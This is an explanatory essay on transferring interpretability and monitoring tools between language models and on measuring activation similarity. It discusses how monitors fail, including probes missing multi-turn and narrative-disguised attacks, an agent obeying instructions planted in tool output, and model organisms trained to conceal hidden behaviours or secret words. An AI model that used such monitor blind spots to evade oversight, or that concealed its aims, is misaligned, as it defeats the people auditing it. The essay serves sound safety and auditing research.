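# Is cross-model activation similarity strong enough for fine-grained auditing of language models?

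## What do auditing tools read, and why is each tied to one model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Auditing a model means finding out what it can do, what it tends to do, and whether training has left it with aims or knowledge that don't show in its answers. Auditors can question the model and study its replies. They can also use several kinds of tool to examine the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Researchers build each tool on a particular model, and it usually gives nonsense on an unrelated one. How much of that work an auditor could reuse depends on how similarly different models represent the same things.

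### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens there in terms that most later work has adopted. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its result back in. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this:

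new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a matrix turns this sum into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the model's prediction.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has six layers and a width of 512, so a passage of 100 tokens yields 600 activations of 512 numbers each. Larger models are wider. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a width of 4,096.

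One of these numbers seldom means much by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets out the common working hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation further along it should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The hypothesis holds for many concepts and fails for some. Even where it holds, finding one direction that controls, say, whether a model refuses a request does not rule out that the model also represents refusal in other ways.

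### Four kinds of tool

A probe takes in an activation and outputs a score for one property. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) builds a probe for harmful requests by averaging the activations of a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer and fitting the weights on 450 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. A linear probe's score depends only on the activation's position along one direction. If the probe performs well, that shows the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

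A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation into a short list of features, each with a strength. Its encoder computes the strengths, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and, in the standard design, the sum of the strengths, which keeps the list short. The dictionary of features is several times longer than the activation. At eight times the width, a model like Llama-3.1-8B gets 32,768 features, of which perhaps 32 to 150 are active on a given token. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. But an SAE can reveal things that the auditor did not think to ask about.

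Auditors use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour rather than to read its activations, by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is usually the mean activation on one set of texts minus the mean on a contrasting set. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built their vector differently but used it in the typical way. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet about a carrot, which the model would normally finish with "rabbit". Adding the vector at the end of the first line made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

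An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes in activations and puts them into words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains one kind, called an oracle. The auditor runs the inspected model on a prompt, saves its activations, and writes the oracle a question with placeholder tokens in front. Software rescales each saved vector to the length of the oracle's own residual stream vector at a placeholder and adds the two, and the oracle then answers the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders need no question. One model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both kinds normally start as copies of the model they will inspect, since that usually works better than starting from a different one. Because verbalisers write free text, an auditor may not know whether a conclusion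 came from the inspected model or the verbaliser. Anthropic warned in its summary of the oracle work that an oracle might make an inference that the inspected model never made.

### Why a tool does not carry over as it stands

A probe from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, has 2,304 weights, one for each number in that model's activations. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model, hold only 1,536 numbers, so 768 of the probe's weights would have nothing to multiply and the probe cannot run on them directly.

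Depth is also a problem, because a property may be easy to read at some layers and hard to read at others, and layer 18 of one model does not necessarily have the same function as layer 18 of another. Even within a single model, the best layer is hard to identify. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tsatsos's selection procedure picked layers ranging from 12 to 23, depending on which prompts were in the training set.

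Tokenizers also differ. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and Qwen's 151,936, and the 2026 forum study *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* counted only 83,499 strings that occur in both. A word that is one token for Gemma may be two for Qwen, in which case there is no matching pair of activations to compare. This is a bigger problem for tools that work token by token than for a probe that averages over a whole passage.

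Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width, 2,048, so a probe moved from one to the other will run without error. Its output will still be meaningless, because nothing in training fixes which direction represents what. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Training that scores only the output therefore doesn't select between these rotated versions.

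The effect appears even in two dimensions. Suppose texts differ only in whether they are toxic (+1) or benign (−1) and whether they are French (+1) or English (−1). Model A stores toxicity in its first number and language in its second, so its toxicity probe reads the first number. Model B stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

| Text | Activation in A | A's probe on A | Activation in B | A's probe on B |
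|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, French | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Toxic, English | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Benign, French | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Benign, English | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 |

On model B, the probe reads the wrong axis. It flags the English texts as toxic and passes the French ones, so it gets two of the four right, no better than guessing. B's second number still separates toxic from benign texts perfectly. A's other tools fail on B in the same way. The steering vector (1, 0), which makes A more toxic, pushes B towards English. A verbaliser trained on A, given B's activation for the toxic French text, would report a benign French one. Anyone who knows the angle can easily fix the probe's error by turning B's activations back by 90 degrees before the probe reads them, or by turning the probe instead.

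A right angle is the normal case in high dimensions, though it may look like a contrived choice. A random rotation in 512 dimensions will usually turn any given direction by about 85 to 95 degrees.

More generally, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models of equal width give identical output scores on every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map relates their final-layer activations. The map may stretch and shear as well as rotate, and a probe built for one model must be adjusted for it to give the same scores on the other. Real models never agree exactly, so only an approximate version of the theorem, which Lee and Kondor also prove, applies to them.

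Trained models show the effect as well. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models that share an architecture and training data but started from different random seeds. An SAE trained on one model and applied unchanged to the deeper layers of another reconstructed the activations less accurately than simply using their average. After a single fitted rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The rotations were about as large as random ones. All of this evidence comes from models with 70 million parameters or fewer, far smaller than any an auditor would worry about.

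Some individual coordinates of the residual stream acquire special significance, so its axes are not wholly arbitrary. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, provisionally traces this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. This is little help to an auditor, because a coordinate can be special in two models without standing for the same thing in both.

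### Three degrees of distance

The source model is the one a tool was built on, and the target model is the one the auditor wants to inspect. How badly the tool fails on the target depends on how the two models are related.

The target most similar to the source model is a copy of it that has been trained further, for example to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Width, depth and tokenizer normally stay the same, and the update starts from the source's own axes, though these drift during training. Tsatsos found that further training had turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but that the old probe still worked about as well as before.

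A model of another size in the same family is less similar. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B share a tokenizer, but their widths are 2,048 and 3,072, so every tool needs some translation between the two activation spaces. A model from another family also has a different tokenizer and training data, so any remaining similarity has to come from both models having learned from similar text.

These distances depend on whether the models descend from the same weights, which their names don't reliably show. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Qwen2.5-14B further, so it is an updated copy of a Qwen model, even though its name starts with "DeepSeek". McCann's nine Pythias have the same name, size and training text, but have no common axes.

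### What reuse would save

Bakker and Louizos (2026) observed in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that for each new model, an auditor may have to collect labelled activations, choose a layer, and then fit and validate another probe. New models come out quickly; each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months.

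Computing is rarely the main burden. A probe is one small regression, and even an activation oracle took Karvonen and colleagues only 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, or 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. Labelling can take more work, depending on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a text is toxic can use the same labelled texts for every model, but one who wants to know whether a model's own replies are unsafe needs new replies from each model, and a person or another classifier has to judge them.

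Reusing a tool across models matters most when access to the target model is restricted. An outside auditor may get the target's activations only briefly or on a limited set of texts, with no chance to train a tool on them. That auditor could develop the tool on open models beforehand. Reuse doesn't help an auditor who sees only the target's written replies, because a probe trained on another model still needs the target's activations as input.

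### Coarse and fine auditing

Much also depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Telling toxic text from benign text is coarse auditing, because there are only two broad classes and much about a text indicates which one it belongs to. Fine-grained auditing looks for something specific, such as an objective that a model has learned to conceal, or one feature among tens of thousands. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. Learning from the activations that the model is playing a guessing game would be a coarse result, while a fine-grained result would identify the word.

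The two jobs require very different accuracy from a transfer. If an imperfect translation turns model B's activations back by 60 degrees instead of 90, A's probe reads 0.87 times toxicity minus 0.5 times language, which still has the correct sign for all four texts. But if the auditor is looking for a trait that shifts the first number by only 0.1, the error from language is five times as large as that shift.

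There is no sharp line between coarse and fine auditing. In one test set, Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so telling harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful is already a finer task than it looks.

According to Barez and colleagues, the prospects for fine-grained methods depend on what independently trained models have in common. If the models converge on similar representations, these methods may transfer readily. If they converge only on similar computations and encode them differently, what an auditor learns from one model may hold only for that model's family or for a single task. Barez and colleagues find stronger evidence for this second, more limited kind of convergence.

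## How accurate must a borrowed tool be?

Researchers have not agreed on how well a tool built on one model must score to be fit for use on another. Bakker and Louizos found that their transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85 per cent of the above-chance performance that the same kind of probe had on the model it was trained on. Whether that is enough depends on the job. The five jobs below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

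| Job | What the tool has to get right | What a failure costs the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases by a broad property, such as toxicity | Bad cases mostly score higher than harmless ones | Time, because more harmless cases come up for reading before each bad one |
| Catching rare cases | Nearly all harmless cases fall below a threshold chosen without labels from the target model | Missed cases, or more false alarms than anyone can check |
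| Reading behavioural properties | The score follows what the target will do, even where the source would act differently | Trust in the target that rests on another model's conduct |
| Identifying single features | The tool picks out one direction among tens of thousands | A wrong explanation, and days spent on a false lead |
| Finding traits that the source model lacks | The tool responds to something that was absent when researchers built it | A clean report on a model that has the trait, with no sign of the error |

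### Ranking cases

Studies of transfer usually compare two probes. Researchers train a native probe on the target model itself. They train a transferred probe on a source model and then apply it to the target. The usual measure for both is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a probe gives a random bad case a higher score than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The retained share compares the two probes after subtracting what guessing would earn:

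retained share = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

An idealised example shows what these numbers leave out. Suppose the scores of harmless transcripts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of bad transcripts follow one with mean d and the same spread. Take one transcript of each kind. The bad score minus the harmless score is normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it is positive is

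AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the native probe separates the groups by d = 3 and the transferred probe by d = 2, their AUROCs are 0.98 and 0.92. The retained share is 87 per cent.

Now suppose the auditor has a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The transferred probe is very useful for ranking them. Its 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts include about 37 of the bad ones, whereas a random 10,000 would include about one. But the auditor has to read more than with the native probe, because the transferred probe ranks about 22,750 harmless transcripts above a typical bad one, compared with about 1,350 for the native probe.

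### Catching rare cases

A monitor that raises alarms needs a threshold. In the same example, 1 per cent of harmless transcripts score above 2.33. At that threshold, recall, the share of bad transcripts that score above it, is Φ(d − 2.33), or 75 per cent for the native probe and 37 per cent for the transferred one. The transferred probe therefore loses about half the recall, even though its retained share is 87 per cent. This proportional loss grows as the auditor raises the threshold.

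| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million transcripts | Bad transcripts caught, native probe (d = 3) | Bad transcripts caught, transferred probe (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 75 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 24 | 4 |

Even at the 1 per cent setting, only about one in 134 alarms from the native probe is real, and one in 271 from the transferred probe. A team with time to check only a hundred false alarms has to use the setting in the bottom row, where the transferred probe finds less than a fifth of what the native probe finds.

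Real scores don't have to follow normal curves. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe for cyberattack requests on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Its AUROC was 0.962. At its stricter setting, it flagged 2 per cent of the harmless prompts and caught 67.6 per cent of the harmful ones, almost exactly what normal curves predict. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that read only the text, had an AUROC of 0.953. It flagged one of the 750 harmless prompts and caught 52.7 per cent of the harmful ones, about twice what normal curves predict. DeepSeek was therefore the better detector for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, despite its lower AUROC.

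The mismatch can be much worse. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used probes to monitor an AI agent that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over the agent's individual attempts. With a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once.

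Part of the difficulty is choosing the threshold. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can make an alarm with a fixed threshold useless. If the target's scores all ran one standard deviation higher than the source's, a threshold chosen for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would give a rate of about 9 per cent, or some 92,000 false alarms in the million transcripts. The auditor therefore has to set the threshold using the target's scores.

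The auditor can limit the false-alarm rate without any labelled bad cases, given enough harmless ones. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at the highest of m harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α only if all m scores miss the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Gao calculates that the auditor needs 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 5 per cent. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1 per cent limit and about 30,000 for a 0.01 per cent limit. If only one case in 10,000 is bad, a few hundred ordinary transcripts will usually contain no bad cases, so the auditor may be able to use them without labelling them.

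The guarantee holds only if the calibration sample resembles the texts that the monitor will later screen. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, set a threshold for 5 per cent false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset and applied it to safe prompts that sound dangerous. Transferred probes flagged 31 per cent of these safe prompts and native probes flagged 27 per cent, so the choice of calibration text caused most of the increase in false alarms and transferring the probe added little.

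The auditor also has to decide what counts as one case, such as a single reply or a whole conversation. Gao points out that a probe with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per reply will flag 40 per cent of harmless ten-reply conversations if its errors are independent.

### Reading what a model will do

Toxicity is an input property, meaning that it depends on the text and not on which model reads it. Whether a model will abandon a correct answer to please a user is a behavioural property, which can differ between models. Alpman and Altun recorded which prompts made each of four models do this. On shared prompts, the models' agreement was only 0.26 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The test covered just 32 claims, so the figure is rough. But with agreement anywhere near that low, a probe that predicted the source model's behaviour perfectly would often be wrong about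 the target. The auditor would have to check the probe against the target's own replies, which is much of the work that borrowing it was meant to save.

Some behavioural facts may be hard to read even with a tool made for the target model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square stood beside the right option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. They used an autoencoder's description of Qwen's activation at the last square to try to determine whether Qwen would have answered that question correctly without the square, which is a fact about Qwen rather than about the text. Giving the autoencoder more layers and positions to read did not help, and neither did training it beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds. They suggest that the activations may hold little information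 about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a borrowed tool would be no worse for this task than one made for the target, but neither would help an auditor.

### Single features and unfamiliar traits

Identifying a feature requires a much lower error rate than sorting texts into two classes. If the target model's sparse autoencoder has 32,768 features and a method for pairing features across models wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the candidates, each source feature gets about 330 false partners along with the true one. To leave only one false partner, the error rate would have to be about 0.003 per cent.

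Tools that produce descriptions in words need a similar check. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of models trained to keep a secret word, counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of models that had a different secret. For versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of these descriptions. Even if every description of the real "book" model mentioned the word, seeing it in a description would raise the odds that the secret was "book" by a factor of only 2.5.

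A tool that produces false leads can leave an auditor worse off than having no tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and set an AI investigator to find them. Using chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. When it could also use a vector to steer the model towards honesty, its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

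The AuditBench models are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden trait. They can be used to test the last job in the table because the auditing tool can predate the trait. AuditBench's sparse autoencoder was trained on activations from the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. On a version of that model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. It surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy. So a tool can help find a new trait when the trait draws on concepts the source model already had. This result doesn't show whether a tool would help find a trait built on something the source model never represented.

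Tests like this also show how much a clean result should reassure an auditor. If a tool finds a trait in half of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm, a clean result only halves the odds that the model has the trait.

### Two comparisons for every transfer claim

A transferred probe's score is hard to interpret without a native probe's score on the same texts. If both scores are poor, the property may not be readable from the target's activations at all. If only the transferred probe scores poorly, the problem is the transfer.

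Alpman and Altun measured how much labelling a borrowed probe saves by working out how many labelled examples from the target a native probe needed to match it. The native probe needed at most four to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe, about 20 for each of two other tasks, and 57 for a task built on mathematics problems. An auditor who can get that many labelled examples has little reason to borrow a probe.

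When bad examples are scarce but harmless ones are plentiful, a native probe can partly compensate by training on more of the harmless ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 harmless emails, rather than the same number as the spam emails, raised the best probes' recall at 1 per cent false alarms by about 9 percentage points. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as they acknowledge, so concealed misconduct may need more examples. A borrowed probe is most clearly useful when the auditor has no examples of the bad behaviour in the target model.

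The other comparison is with a classifier that sees only the text. Gao shows that activations cannot add information to the full text for a reader that can apply any rule to it. The model computes its activations from the text, so such a reader could recompute them. Real classifiers can't do that, so activations may still help in practice, and how much they help depends on the text-only classifier. In one test by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B judged when a passage was written, or the writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add.

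A fair test trains the text classifier on the same labels as the probe. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) ran this test on harmful requests. Its activation monitors reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar prompts. On reworded prompts, a linear probe's AUROC was 0.015 higher than that of a classifier using sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise the text), but the probe caught slightly fewer harmful prompts at a matched false-alarm rate. Another activation monitor, Latent Guard, caught 23 per cent of the reworded harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32 per cent of them with no more false alarms.

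Other results favour activations. When Alpman and Altun padded malicious prompts with 100 harmless words, a small text classifier lost 84 percentage points of recall and their transferred probe lost 3. In long agent sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, against 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a language model reading the text. This second comparison is less controlled, because the probe was trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model given a written policy.

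Text-only methods have been hard to beat on behavioural questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI predictors judge whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions. If a text classifier does as well as a transferred probe, reading activations has added nothing to detection, though the probe may still be worth running because it takes so little compute.

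### Standards for deployed probes and for audits

Companies that run probes on live traffic give priority to limiting false alarms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work behind Google's probes for cyberattack requests. When they chose thresholds, they weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. It missed 9 per cent of short attacks, 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised in a narrative. Since a native probe developed for production misses this many attacks, it would be unreasonable to demand near-perfect recall from a borrowed one.

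Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of prompts, go to the language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) likewise describes a production system with a linear probe as its first stage. Its developers judged the whole system by the share of real traffic it refused in its first week and by how many serious vulnerabilities human attackers found per thousand attempts.

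A borrowed probe could serve as the first stage even if it raised a fair number of false alarms, since the second stage can clear them. But an attack that the first stage passes as harmless never reaches the second. In the million-transcript example, the transferred probe, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, would send about 10,000 transcripts to the second stage and miss 63 of the 100 bad ones.

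Auditing benchmarks test whether the investigator can name the hidden trait. In AuditBench, the investigator gets ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. The best tool, which needed no access to activations, had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. It raised success from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent. A borrowed tool that reads activations has to do better than that, or find traits that such prompting misses, to justify the extra access.

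An average over many traits can still hide poor results on one of them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models giving clinical advice. All three tools that used the models' internals helped it find racial bias, but steering cut its success on age bias by 21 percentage points. An auditor who cares about one trait therefore needs results for that kind of trait, including how often the tool detects it in models that don't have it. Bazzani and Mossing measured such false alarms when they tested whether descriptions reveal that a model has invented a fact. About 1 per cent of descriptions indicated an invention when the model had made nothing up.

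## How is activation similarity measured?

An auditor can test a borrowed tool directly on labelled cases from the target model, but this requires labels and a new test for every tool. A similarity score needs only unlabelled texts. To compute one, researchers run the same n texts through both models and keep one activation per text from a chosen layer, usually the average over the text's tokens or the activation at its last token. Both options avoid matching tokens across tokenizers. They stack the activations into two tables, X for one model and Y for the other. Row i of both tables comes from the same text, and the number of columns in each is that model's width. The formulas below apply after subtracting each column's mean.

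Researchers can then check whether texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, which doesn't require pairing up the columns. Or they can fit a map, a function that estimates one model's activations from the other's, and measure its error.

### Comparing relations among texts

The product XXᵀ holds one number for every pair of texts: the inner product of their activations, which is large when both are long and point the same way. YYᵀ has the same n rows and n columns, even if the models differ in width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) treats each of these tables as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them. In its linear version, the formula simplifies to

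CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, list which changes leave each common score as it was. Rotating a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not affect CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does.

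Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of texts by how dissimilar their activations are in each model, then correlates the two rankings.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is more local. For each text, the researcher finds the k texts with the closest activations in X and the k closest in Y, and counts how many are on both lists:

overlap = (texts on both lists) / k, averaged over all n texts

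Only the order of the distances counts. Squaring every distance in one model would leave the overlap unchanged.

### Fitting a map

Anchor texts are the texts on which researchers fit a map. Least squares finds the matrix W that brings XW as close as possible to Y. With few anchor texts such a map overfits, so researchers often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of W's squared entries. The solution is

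W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. A ridge map can rotate, stretch and shear the activations, and it can drop some directions altogether.

A Procrustes rotation cannot stretch or shear. It is the matrix R that brings XR closest to Y while preserving all lengths and angles. To find it, the researcher computes the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out Σ gives the solution:

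R = UVᵀ

R may include a reflection as well as a rotation. If the models differ in width, no rotation can match the two whole spaces, so the same formula rotates a subspace of one onto a subspace of the other and discards the rest.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used rotations and ridge maps, which can also stretch and shear, to transfer steering vectors between language models. Each steering vector was the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They fitted the maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. The rotation achieved 92 per cent of the ridge map's steering effect, so stretching and shearing added little for these directions.

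A map's low error on its own anchor texts is almost no evidence that two models are similar. With 1,000 anchor texts and a width of 4,096, a least-squares map will normally reproduce Y exactly, even if Y is random noise. Simon Kornblith and others made the general point in 2019 that once the width reaches the number of texts, a score unchanged by any invertible linear map cannot distinguish between models. Researchers therefore score maps on texts held out from the fitting.

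When a map between two models stretches activations, steering vectors and probes have to be converted in opposite ways. According to Yao and colleagues, if a matrix A turns the source's activations into the target's, a steering vector v becomes Av and a probe's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. If A multiplies one coordinate by 10, the steering vector's entry there must also be multiplied by 10, but the probe's weight on that coordinate must be divided by 10 for the probe to give the same score. The two rules are the same if A is a pure rotation.

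### Two scores that mislead

Let a, b and c be independent signals with variance 1. Suppose that b is the property the auditor wants to read, and that two models, each with a width of 2, have the activations

X = (10a, b) and Y = (10a, c)

Over many texts, XᵀX/n and YᵀY/n both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal, and XᵀY/n has 100 and 0. All other entries are zero. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999

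The score is nearly perfect even though b is absent from Y and no tool could recover it from there. This happens because CKA squares the variances, so a signal with 100 times the variance gets 10,000 times the weight.

Now suppose that the models hold the same two signals at different strengths:

X = (10a, b) and Y = (a, 10b)

Here XᵀY/n has 10 and 10 on the diagonal, so

CKA = (10² + 10²) / (100² + 1²) = 200 / 10,001 = 0.02

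But dividing the first number by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 turns X into Y exactly. Every linear probe built on one model works on the other after this adjustment.

The other scores give different results for the same two pairs. The neighbour figures in the table are approximations for normally distributed signals, 1,000 texts and k = 10.

| Measure | X = (10a, b), Y = (10a, c) | X = (10a, b), Y = (a, 10b) |
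|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 30% | about 13% |
| Variance explained by the best linear map | 99% | 100% |
| Variance explained by the best rotation | 98% | −60% (worse than guessing the mean) |
| Can a probe for b carry over? | No | Yes, with a linear map |

An overall error can fail to reveal the loss of b, just as CKA does. In the first pair, the linear map explains 99 per cent of the variance because a accounts for nearly all of that variance, but the map explains none of b. An auditor can avoid this problem by scoring the map only along the direction that the tool reads. Neighbour overlap falls when b is missing, because a text's closest neighbours have almost the same a, and the small signals determine which of them are closest. But the overlap is also low for the second pair, where nothing is missing.

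Ridge regression can lose a weak signal too. In the second pair, a penalty λ equal to the number of texts would halve the weight for b but reduce the weight for a by only 1 per cent.

Real models do have such lopsided activations. When Murphy and Brostow clipped extreme values at the 95th percentile, the average CKA between language models from different families rose from 0.76 to 0.88. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues compared language models with image models and found that three directions carried 80 per cent of the weight in CKA.

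CKA also gives the same value in both directions, whereas transfer can work in only one. If X = (a, b) and Y holds only a, CKA is 0.71 in either direction. Every probe built on Y will work on X, but a probe for b built on X will fail on Y because Y does not contain b. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports an asymmetry of this general kind in 638 pairs of models for different kinds of data. Models of images and of three-dimensional shapes aligned towards language models more than language models aligned towards them, as measured by a neighbour score that depends on direction. CKA and mutual nearest neighbours showed no difference between directions on the same pairs.

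### Chance, layer search and calibration

Even two unrelated models do not score zero on CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that its chance level grows with the ratio of width to the number of texts. For pure noise of width d in both models, it works out at about

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

At a width of 4,096, the chance level of CKA would be 0.8 with 1,024 texts and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models each trained on a single language, using translations of the same sentences. CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 for matched sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones.

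Much of this chance score comes from each text's inner product with itself, which is large in both tables even if the models have nothing in common. Debiased CKA leaves out those entries and corrects the remaining averages, so unrelated models score zero on average, though individual scores can be slightly negative. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison of word directions, debiased CKA was 0.78 in late layers and 0.002 after they shuffled the words.

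Searching over layers inflates similarity scores even after debiasing. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would exceed the average by about 3.2 standard deviations by chance. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

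Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with null calibration. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each row of X now sits beside the activation for a random text, and recomputes the score. After a few hundred shuffles, the researcher sets a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescales the original score:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

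A raw score of 0.78 becomes 0.73 if τ is 0.17, but only 0.27 if τ is 0.70. If the raw score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the researcher applies each shuffle to every layer and takes the highest shuffled score over all pairs, so that τ accounts for how much searching many pairs raises the top score by chance.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the case for a narrower one

Gröger and colleagues developed this method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images.

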